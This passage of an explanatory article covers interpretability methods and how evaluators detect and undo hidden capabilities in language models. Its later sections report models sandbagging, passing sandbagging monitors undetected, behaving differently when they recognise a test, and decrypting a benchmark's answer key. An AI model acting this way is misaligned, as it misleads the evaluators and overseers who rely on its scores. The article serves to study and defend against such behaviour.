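Later work found that other heads matter more when a model learns a task from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much each head in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, contributed to tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals or naming a country's capital. The most important heads attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but several did not behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens. The combined outputs of the important heads form a "function vector" that represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream often made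 the model do the task on a prompt without examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to about seven billion weights. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy on few-shot prompts more than removing the induction heads did, especially in the larger models. The two kinds are distinct, but many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

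The 2022 and 2025 results may both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson's group compared how well a model predicts late tokens in a text with how well it predicts early ones, while Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers to few-shot questions. Still, an evaluator who found induction heads in a large model and assumed they explained its few-shot ability would have been studying the wrong heads.

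### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues looked for neurons (the individual units of MLP layers) that each had one understandable role. They thought this was the clearest way to understand MLP layers, but they found few such neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is anything the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French.

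The residual stream has too few dimensions to give each MLP neuron its own. In a 50-layer model with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions but the network has to represent three features. The network can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. It stores several features at once by adding their vectors, and reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction.

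| Active features | Stored vector | Reading for feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, it recovers feature 1 perfectly when that feature is active alone. When two features are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. So the arrangement works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only about 0.03% of the time. A space of 768 dimensions contains far more than 768 directions that are nearly perpendicular, so a real model can store many more features than dimensions with little interference between any two.

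### Separating the features

In 2021, as Chris Olah later recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team had no way to extract features from a model. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each vector x from inside the model as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f

W_enc and b compute one activation for each feature, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W_dec rebuilds the vector from the rest. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f, where the second term penalises activity. In the example above, (1, 0) can be written as feature 1 alone or as twice feature 1 plus feature 2 plus feature 3. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the first has a total activity of 1 and the second has 4, so the first has the smaller penalty.

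An autoencoder shows which features are present, but not how an MLP layer computed them. A transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used a version in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

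With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the researchers run a prompt and freeze the attention patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. The graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%, but tens of thousands of connections can remain.

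### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the answer through these steps:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
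3. The "Texas" and "name a capital" features together activate features that favour the word "Austin".

A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside these steps. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers checked the graph against Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "name a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not respond this way, so these results are good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate step about the state.

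Tracing can also show that a model works differently than researchers expected. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the line, and changing them there changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they studied. They had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

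### How closely the substitute matches the model

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the 18-layer model, the substitute with 10 million features chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For an attribution graph, the researchers add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly on that prompt. Because the correction terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

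The researchers checked the mechanisms by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. In another test, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A graph is therefore a reasonable guide to a mechanism that spans a few layers, but it is less reliable for one that spans most of the network.

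The correction terms have no interpretation, which in one case kept researchers from tracing why a model refused a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the active nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms. The researchers suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a serious limitation for evaluators, since unexpected capabilities may well appear on unusual prompts.

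Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the probability of the new one, but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". The 2021 analysis of induction heads could explain that match. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

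Researchers can also mislabel a feature. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were able to correct the label by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every relevant case for features related to refusal or deception.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, tries only to read what a model represents at a given layer. It could show that "Texas" is present, but not which components put it there. The lens estimates how small changes to the residual stream at that layer tend to affect the model's later computation, averages these estimates over many texts, and uses the result to translate the stream into tokens. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that groups similar vectors, makes a separate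 estimate for each group, and largely ignores groups that give poor readings. This version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

### Training models that are easier to read

Researchers can make circuits easier to trace by training a network with fewer connections than an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

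To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level, replacing each removed part's activation with its average value. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit without knowing the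 task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list grows, so it can be too low in a long nested list. In ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

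*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have explainable roles, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models used for comparison.

Interpreting sparse models takes a lot of labor and compute. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of researcher time on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, using linear maps to translate between the two, but the results are preliminary. Evaluators can't yet use this approach to fully explain a commercial model.

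### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Even when an account of a circuit is correct, the rest of the network may do something else on an untested input. Ruling that out requires a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method that Gross and colleagues used on transformers with a single head. In this method, researchers convert an explanation E into a program V(θ, E) that takes the weights θ and returns a bound on the model's performance. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so the bound also measures the quality of the explanation.

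Wu and others applied the method in 2024 to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had yielded no useful guarantee, which suggests that those explanations left out something important.

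According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle to larger proofs is the many small, unstructured errors that an explanation leaves over. Suppose there are 100 such errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 1. Depth makes this worse. If the proof must allow for each layer enlarging the error by 10%, the allowance grows about 9,400-fold over 96 layers. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, which would make larger models more manageable but no longer give a guarantee.

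Safety evaluators would also need a different kind of bound. The proofs so far give a lower bound on a model's accuracy at an exactly defined task, such as picking the largest of four numbers. Proving that a model can't help design a pathogen would require an upper bound on its success rate that holds for every possible prompt, and a definition of success precise enough for a program to check. The proof would cover only one set of weights, so anyone who fine-tuned the model would need a new one.

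### Explaining a known ability and finding an unknown one

Lindsey and colleagues knew that Haiku could name the capital before they traced how it did so. An attribution graph always starts from a prompt and an output, so it explains something the model has already done. To discover an ability nobody has seen, a researcher would need to find it among the features or weights without the right prompt.

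Researchers could look for latent capabilities in the list of a model's features. Reading labels for Haiku's 30 million features at one per second would take nearly a year, although an AI model could write and search the labels. But a feature for software exploits shows only that the model represents the subject. The model might use that feature to recognise and refuse requests for exploits, whether or not it can write a working one.

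The connections between features would be more informative, because they show what the model does with them. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these connections directly from the substitute's weights, and found that many of the largest linked unrelated features, because of the same interference that Turner and colleagues found in their one-layer model. To filter out connections between features that are seldom active together, the researchers adjusted each connection V_ij from feature i to feature j using the features' activations, a_i and a_j, in sample text:

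adjusted connection = V_ij × (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

With the filter applied, many more of the connections made sense. But the filter would discard a connection that matters only after a rare password, as would ranking paths by average effect. It also hides cases where one feature suppresses another, because the two are then seldom active together. It therefore works best for common behaviour, which ordinary testing is most likely to find.

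The bracket circuit comes closer to a real discovery, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict behaviour that they then confirmed. But they found a weakness in a known skill, in a small model trained to be readable. Finding an unknown skill in a large commercial model would be much harder.

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for trying to understand how AI models work. He called the current lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a phrase *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive, and would also show a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic largely because, within a few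 years, researchers had gone from a handful of understandable neurons to millions of features and the first traced circuits.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to this line of research a month later in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argued that the mechanisms of large models are probably too complex to explain briefly enough for a person to understand, and that researchers should study the models at a higher level, through patterns spread across many neurons. The proofs by Gross and colleagues give this some support, because a short explanation lost much of the guarantee even for a model with one attention head. But an incomplete explanation can still be useful. The account of the Dallas prompt leaves out most of what Haiku computes, yet it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers swapped Texas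 for California.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues wrote that progress in such work, including their own, had disappointed them. They found that most existing methods struggle when large models act as agents in complex settings and reason at length, which is the behaviour that now matters most. They proposed choosing problems that bear directly on safety and measuring progress on tasks with testable results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as an example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

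Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The other reason is that models have misbehaved in real settings, and investigators need to know what the models were computing at the time.

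Both teams still consider interpretability useful, and two of Anthropic's new priorities are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The evidence supports these more modest aims better than it supports a scan that lists a model's abilities. Such monitoring could reveal an unknown capability if the model uses it while researchers are watching, but it is much less likely to find one that the model never uses.

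## Finding capabilities that a model suppresses

An ability can stay hidden for several reasons, and the evaluator's best response depends on which one applies. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Refusals are usually easy to recognise, and the evaluator can ask for a version of the model without that training. A model may also imitate weak text, so if a prompt reads like a beginner's homework, the most likely continuation contains a beginner's mistakes. Developers sometimes train a model to lose a skill, such as answering questions about dangerous pathogens, and the model may then fail even if it still has the skill. Models can also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models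 did this in controlled settings without being told to.

All of these except refusals can produce wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes, and repeating the test will mostly produce more wrong answers. Fine-tuning often elicits the ability, but it may also teach the model something new. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect and undo suppression inside the network.

### Why training can leave the mechanism in place

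If fine-tuning penalises an output, a small change late in the model's computation may be enough to prevent it, and the earlier steps can stay unchanged.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this idea on networks whose abilities they knew. They counted a network as having a capability if a simple linear formula, applied to its internal vectors at some layer, gives the right answer, even if the network never outputs that answer. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b" on strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a". A network could get every fine-tuning example right by counting "a" and adding one. When "b" had been rare in the original training, the fine-tuned networks did well only on strings that followed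 this pattern.

These networks no longer output the number of "a"s, but a linear formula could still read it from their internal vectors. After fine-tuning with small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back and made the new one worse. Jain and colleagues call the small added computation a "wrapper" around the original ability. Larger steps sometimes changed the original computation more.

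They also trained language models on simple children's stories and then trained them to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in training. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had twists, compared with 31% of the second's. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The second model had caught up by step 3,000.

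The quick return suggests that much of the first model's ability had survived. It also means that a company could accidentally undo a model's safety training when it fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. But these were small models with narrow skills, and the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to suppress those skills, so the experiments don't show that every form of removal would fail.

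### Resetting one direction inside the model

If suppression is only a thin layer over an intact ability, an evaluator with access to the model's internals might be able to undo it without training. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Linh Le, Hong Kiat Tan and David Williams-King describe a method that works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 40 questions in two conditions, one in which it answers honestly and one in which it suppresses its ability. Save the residual stream's vector at the last token each time.
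2. At each layer, subtract the average suppressed vector from the average honest one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. Calculate the honest vectors' average coordinate along v, called t*.
4. During the test, replace every vector h at a few chosen layers with

h − (h · v) v + t* v

The formula replaces the part of h along v with the honest value and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, if v is (1, 0) and t* is 68, the vector (−28, 5) becomes (68, 5). The inserted value is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

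An automatic search selects up to five layers to edit, at each step adding the one that brings the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. In a password-locked version of Llama-3-8B, editing the five selected layers restored all the hidden performance, while editing five random layers restored 74%. Editing all the candidate layers at once restored only 45%, because so many changes disrupted the rest of the computation.

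Le and colleagues tested the method on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which answered school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. The edit closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the scores without the password and the scores with it. Setting a random direction the same way closed almost none of the gap. In tests on two of the models, five pairs of honest and suppressed runs were enough to find the direction.

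### Why smaller changes fail

Hofstätter and others had earlier concluded that changing activations does not bring out hidden abilities. They added a fixed amount to the activations along a direction instead of setting the coordinate along that direction to a particular value. Le and colleagues attribute the different results to a threshold.

In the locked Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. When the researchers moved it gradually from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance, then rose steeply. The midpoint of the rise was about 61% of the way, at a coordinate of roughly +31. An evaluator who added only 40 to the coordinate would reach +12, see little improvement, and might conclude that the direction was irrelevant.

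Setting the coordinate to zero can fail for the same reason. In this model, it closed 34% of the gap on average, compared with 98% for the honest value. In the 32-billion-weight model, the figures were 6% and 94%. Zero did work in some other models, where the honest value was close enough to it. Le and colleagues mapped the threshold in detail in only one model, so its position may differ in others. An evaluator who tries such an edit should test a wide range of values before giving up on it.

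### Code, free text and circuit-breaking

When the hidden skill was coding, the edit restored 92% to 105% of the gap in three locked coding models. In Qwen3-4B, a general model, it restored only 39% and also lowered the score with the password by 22 percentage points. These locks may have been fairly easy to undo, because setting the coordinate to zero often recovered much of the gap too.

The edit also worked on models rewarded during training for answering wrongly when the prompt suggested a test, provided they answered with a single choice. When one of these models wrote free text, the suppression was spread over many tokens. In three of four training runs, the researchers found no edit that restored the ability and kept the text fluent.

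The method failed on a password-locked model that the researchers then trained with circuit-breaking, which changes a model's internal representations so that they no longer lead to the unwanted output. The edit had closed 99% of the gap before circuit-breaking, but afterwards it made the score slightly worse, and fine-tuning closed no more than 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it answered nearly as well as before when given the password.

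Le and colleagues suggest that the edit fails because later layers redirect the computation again each time the model runs. More elaborate edits brought the internal vectors close to their unlocked values but still recovered nothing. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will perform as it does when honest just because its activations look honest.

In a test on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter's group, the edit seemed to close 89% of the gap when the researchers measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the edit closed 35% of the gap when only coherent answers were counted. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how much usable ability an evaluator has recovered.

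### Changes in how attention heads vary together

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for suppression in the relationships between attention heads, using a neuroscience method for studying connections between brain regions. They gave four models with 20 to 70 billion weights the same 400 questions under two prompts, one with an instruction to answer correctly and the other with a reason to answer wrongly. For each head, they recorded the output at the last token of the prompt.

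They then measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together from question to question. Since each output is a vector, a pair has several correlations, ρ₁ to ρ_K, which they combined into one score:

S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

The formula gives strong correlations extra weight. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the score, and one of 0.9 adds 0.83. The researchers linked the 25% of pairs with the highest scores. They also used separate questions and an honest prompt to sort the heads into groups whose outputs tended to vary together.

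Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer links within their own groups. In Mistral-24B, the average head had such links to 7.0% of the model's other heads when the model answered honestly and 5.9% when it sandbagged. The share fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points in all four models under each of four ways of grouping the heads. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points. Asking for random answers or refusals, which the researchers tried in two models, also had a much smaller effect than sandbagging, so the drop isn't simply due to the model failing to give correct answers.

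To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers switched off the small fraction that had lost the most links within their groups. They compared the result with switching off three kinds of random selection: any heads, the same number from each layer, and heads with a similar number of links. Switching off the chosen heads restored more performance than the average of each random control in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points.

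The gains were uneven. Switching off the chosen heads raised Mistral-24B's score on MMLU from 24% to 53%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. When the researchers combined the edit with a prompt containing five worked examples, Llama-3.3-70B improved from 20% to 47%. But when they combined it with a prompt that already started the model's reply, Qwen3-32B improved only from 67.75% to 68%, a slightly smaller gain than from switching off random heads. Niyigaba and colleagues note that they have not shown that the change in links causes sandbagging.

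### Comparison with fine-tuning and noise

Another way to look for suppression is to add small random numbers to all of a model's weights. This normally makes a model perform worse, so if its score rises, the noise may have disrupted the suppression more than the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, found such rises in models instructed to underperform and in password-locked models. Noise never improved the locked models when the prompt contained the password, as one would expect if the noise works by disrupting the lock.

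Later results were less encouraging. The table compares noise with full fine-tuning and the two newer methods. The results for Niyigaba and colleagues' method come from a stronger version that trains a few numbers for each chosen head instead of switching the head off.

| Method | Share of gap restored in the eleven locked models (Le and colleagues) | MMLU score of sandbagging Mistral-24B, 24% before (Niyigaba and colleagues) | Same for Qwen3-32B, 27% before |
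|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one coordinate | 94–101% | not tested | not tested |
| Training the chosen heads | not tested | 71% | 70% |
| Full fine-tuning | 90–103% | 68% | 64% |
| Noise in the weights | 0–3% | 33% | 56% |

Setting the coordinate matched fine-tuning but did not clearly beat it. Its advantages are that it changes no weights, needs no correct answers and shows where in the network the suppression takes effect. Training only the chosen heads scored somewhat higher than fine-tuning and varied much less between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation over five runs was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for fine-tuning.

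That comparison used only four demonstrations, which may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock a model on MMLU. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two locked Mistral models from Hofstätter's group. Full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18% on these models, while training the chosen heads reached 52% on both. But starting the model's reply with a short phrase that committed it to a correct answer reached 57% and 50% with no training, so an evaluator should try such prompts before editing a model's internals.

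### The need for an honest condition

Both of the newer methods compare a suppressed model with an honest one. In most of these experiments, the researchers could produce honest behaviour at will, with a password or a change of prompt. An evaluator looking for an unknown capability can't do this, and one who could would have little need for either method.

Evaluators wouldn't know the password, but a partial substitute is sometimes available. Niyigaba and colleagues therefore analysed the locked models without the password, using the prompt that started the model's reply as a stand-in for the honest condition. This works only if the prompt already brings out some of the ability. Le and colleagues tried to find a direction without the password by using the model's internal response to correct answers on a harmless subject. That direction closed about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous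 knowledge.

The honest examples can come from a harmless subject. A direction found using school science questions with the password included restored about 90% of the hidden performance on hazardous questions, so the direction seems to represent the suppression rather than the topic. An evaluator who can unlock a model on a harmless subject might therefore be able to use the same method on a dangerous one.

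But the suppression has to work the same way in both cases. Directions from models instructed to underperform restored almost nothing in models that researchers had locked by fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore can't tell a model to sandbag, measure the direction, and expect it to reveal sandbagging that came from training. Even between separately trained models with the same kind of lock, a direction closed only 48% to 76% of the gap. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work at all on sandbagging that no researcher designed.

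Adding noise to a model can reveal suppression if the model's test score rises. This method requires a test that can be scored but not a condition in which the model answers honestly, so it is worth trying even though it works poorly on many locked models. If the score doesn't rise, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't suppressing a capability.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can suppress an ability during tests only if the tests differ in some way from ordinary use. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had two models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' work. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 50.6% of its own tests of Astra at the highest reasoning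 setting. These figures count only awareness that the models write down, and Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than Sol.

Test awareness mainly complicates measuring propensity, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats test awareness as part of the question of whether test results hold in real use. It describes fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

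*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

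*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. The model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two may be compatible because the added sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test. Peralice calls the findings very tentative.

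These results all concern what models choose to do. Recognising a test doesn't change a model's weights or the capabilities they support, but it can change the model's score on a capability test. In an experiment that Ivanov quotes, evaluators planted false labels in some tasks, and GPT-5 refused more often when the labels suggested a test of dangerous cyber capabilities. Its score on such a test would understate its ability. Evaluators can count refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This doesn't work for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because its wrong answers may look like genuine mistakes. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

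Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web, then located and decrypted the answers. Those successes were evidence that it could identify a benchmark and decrypt its answer key, but not that it could find the information by searching.

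Tests of propensity therefore need to closely resemble ordinary use. In a capability test, it matters less whether the model recognises that it is being tested, as long as it makes a full attempt and has no access to the answers.

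## What a low score can and cannot show

An evaluator usually can't see whether a model made a full attempt, so a low score has more possible explanations than a success. If a model takes over a test network, and the evaluator has ruled out luck and leaked answers, that one success shows that the model can do it under the test conditions. A failed test rules out only one procedure, whereas proving that the model can't do the task requires ruling out every procedure the stated conditions allow, including those nobody has tried.

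A model's score can depend heavily on the procedure used to test it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of agent programs on 89 command-line tasks, in which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the program. A tester who used only the weakest program could have measured the 20% accurately and still badly underestimated the model's ability.

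A success also supports only claims about the task that was tested. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Picking Vientiane from the list takes less knowledge than naming it unaided. Similarly, a model's success at finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not directly show that it can help someone work out why an experiment failed.

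### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A valid score is a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least that well. To release a model safely, a company usually needs an upper bound, a level of dangerous performance that the model will not exceed. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Joshua Clymer for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines when a developer can treat an elicited score as an upper bound.

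The developer chooses a measure of harm and builds a test task that resembles the dangerous work. It then elicits the best performance it can from the model on that task and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use. Clymer distinguishes two things the elicitation may have to bound.

A low score can put an upper bound on what people could do with the model. The developer hires a team to stand in for the people it is worried about, and the bound holds if the team has more labour and skill than they do. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and are probably more skilled. The team could not match everyone who works on openly available models, but it can read whatever they publish, as a terrorist can, so it should keep its advantage over the terrorists.

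A model might also behave by itself in ways that it did not in the test, because something in a real situation brings out that behaviour. This can happen without anyone trying to misuse the model, so comparing labour and skill doesn't help. The developer instead has to build a version of the model, usually by fine-tuning, that performs at least as well in the test as the original might in use.

Both bounds apply only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. Clymer suggests repeating the evaluation as prompting, tools and training methods improve. This works if the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can then respond to a worse result. Once people have downloaded the weights, a later test can show that the first bound was too low, but the developer can't recall the copies.

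### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Clymer's argument for fine-tuning uses one set of tasks for training and another for testing, and it has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes underperformance, through a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it punishes.

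If all three hold, the trained model's test score is close to the best it can do. Clymer focuses on sandbagging, but the same reasoning applies to a model that underperforms because it imitates mediocre human work or avoids harmful subjects.

**Underperformance may be missing from the training tasks.** If the developer draws the training and test sets at random from the same large collection, any common kind of underperformance should appear in both. But dangerous tasks are scarce. Suppose a developer has only ten, puts five in each set, and the model underperforms on just one of them. There is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set, so the model is never trained on it.

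Developers deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. The more the tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to underperform only on the test tasks. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a score that may include newly taught skill and one that may miss a hidden skill. The first error is safer when the score is meant as an upper bound on what the model can do.

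Even when the tasks are alike, supervised fine-tuning differs from the test because the model predicts the next token of an answer that someone else wrote, rather than continuing its own text. Models may be able to tell the two apart, because someone else's answer can contain tokens that they would have been unlikely to choose. A model could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully during training and go back to underperforming when it writes for itself. To prevent this, developers could splice human writing into the model's own answers at irregular points, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts.

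**The training signal may reward the wrong thing.** Training on demonstrations penalizes underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do. Even a skilled person's demonstration may not suit the model. On METR's machine learning research problems, for example, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to work like the experts would discourage frequent scoring, which may suit the agent better. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on weak demonstrations from an older model, the locked models often stayed far below their real level.

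Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone or something has to grade the attempts. If the graders can't tell an excellent answer from a good one, the model gets the same reward for either, and it may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. Clymer expects this problem to become serious mainly when models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes.

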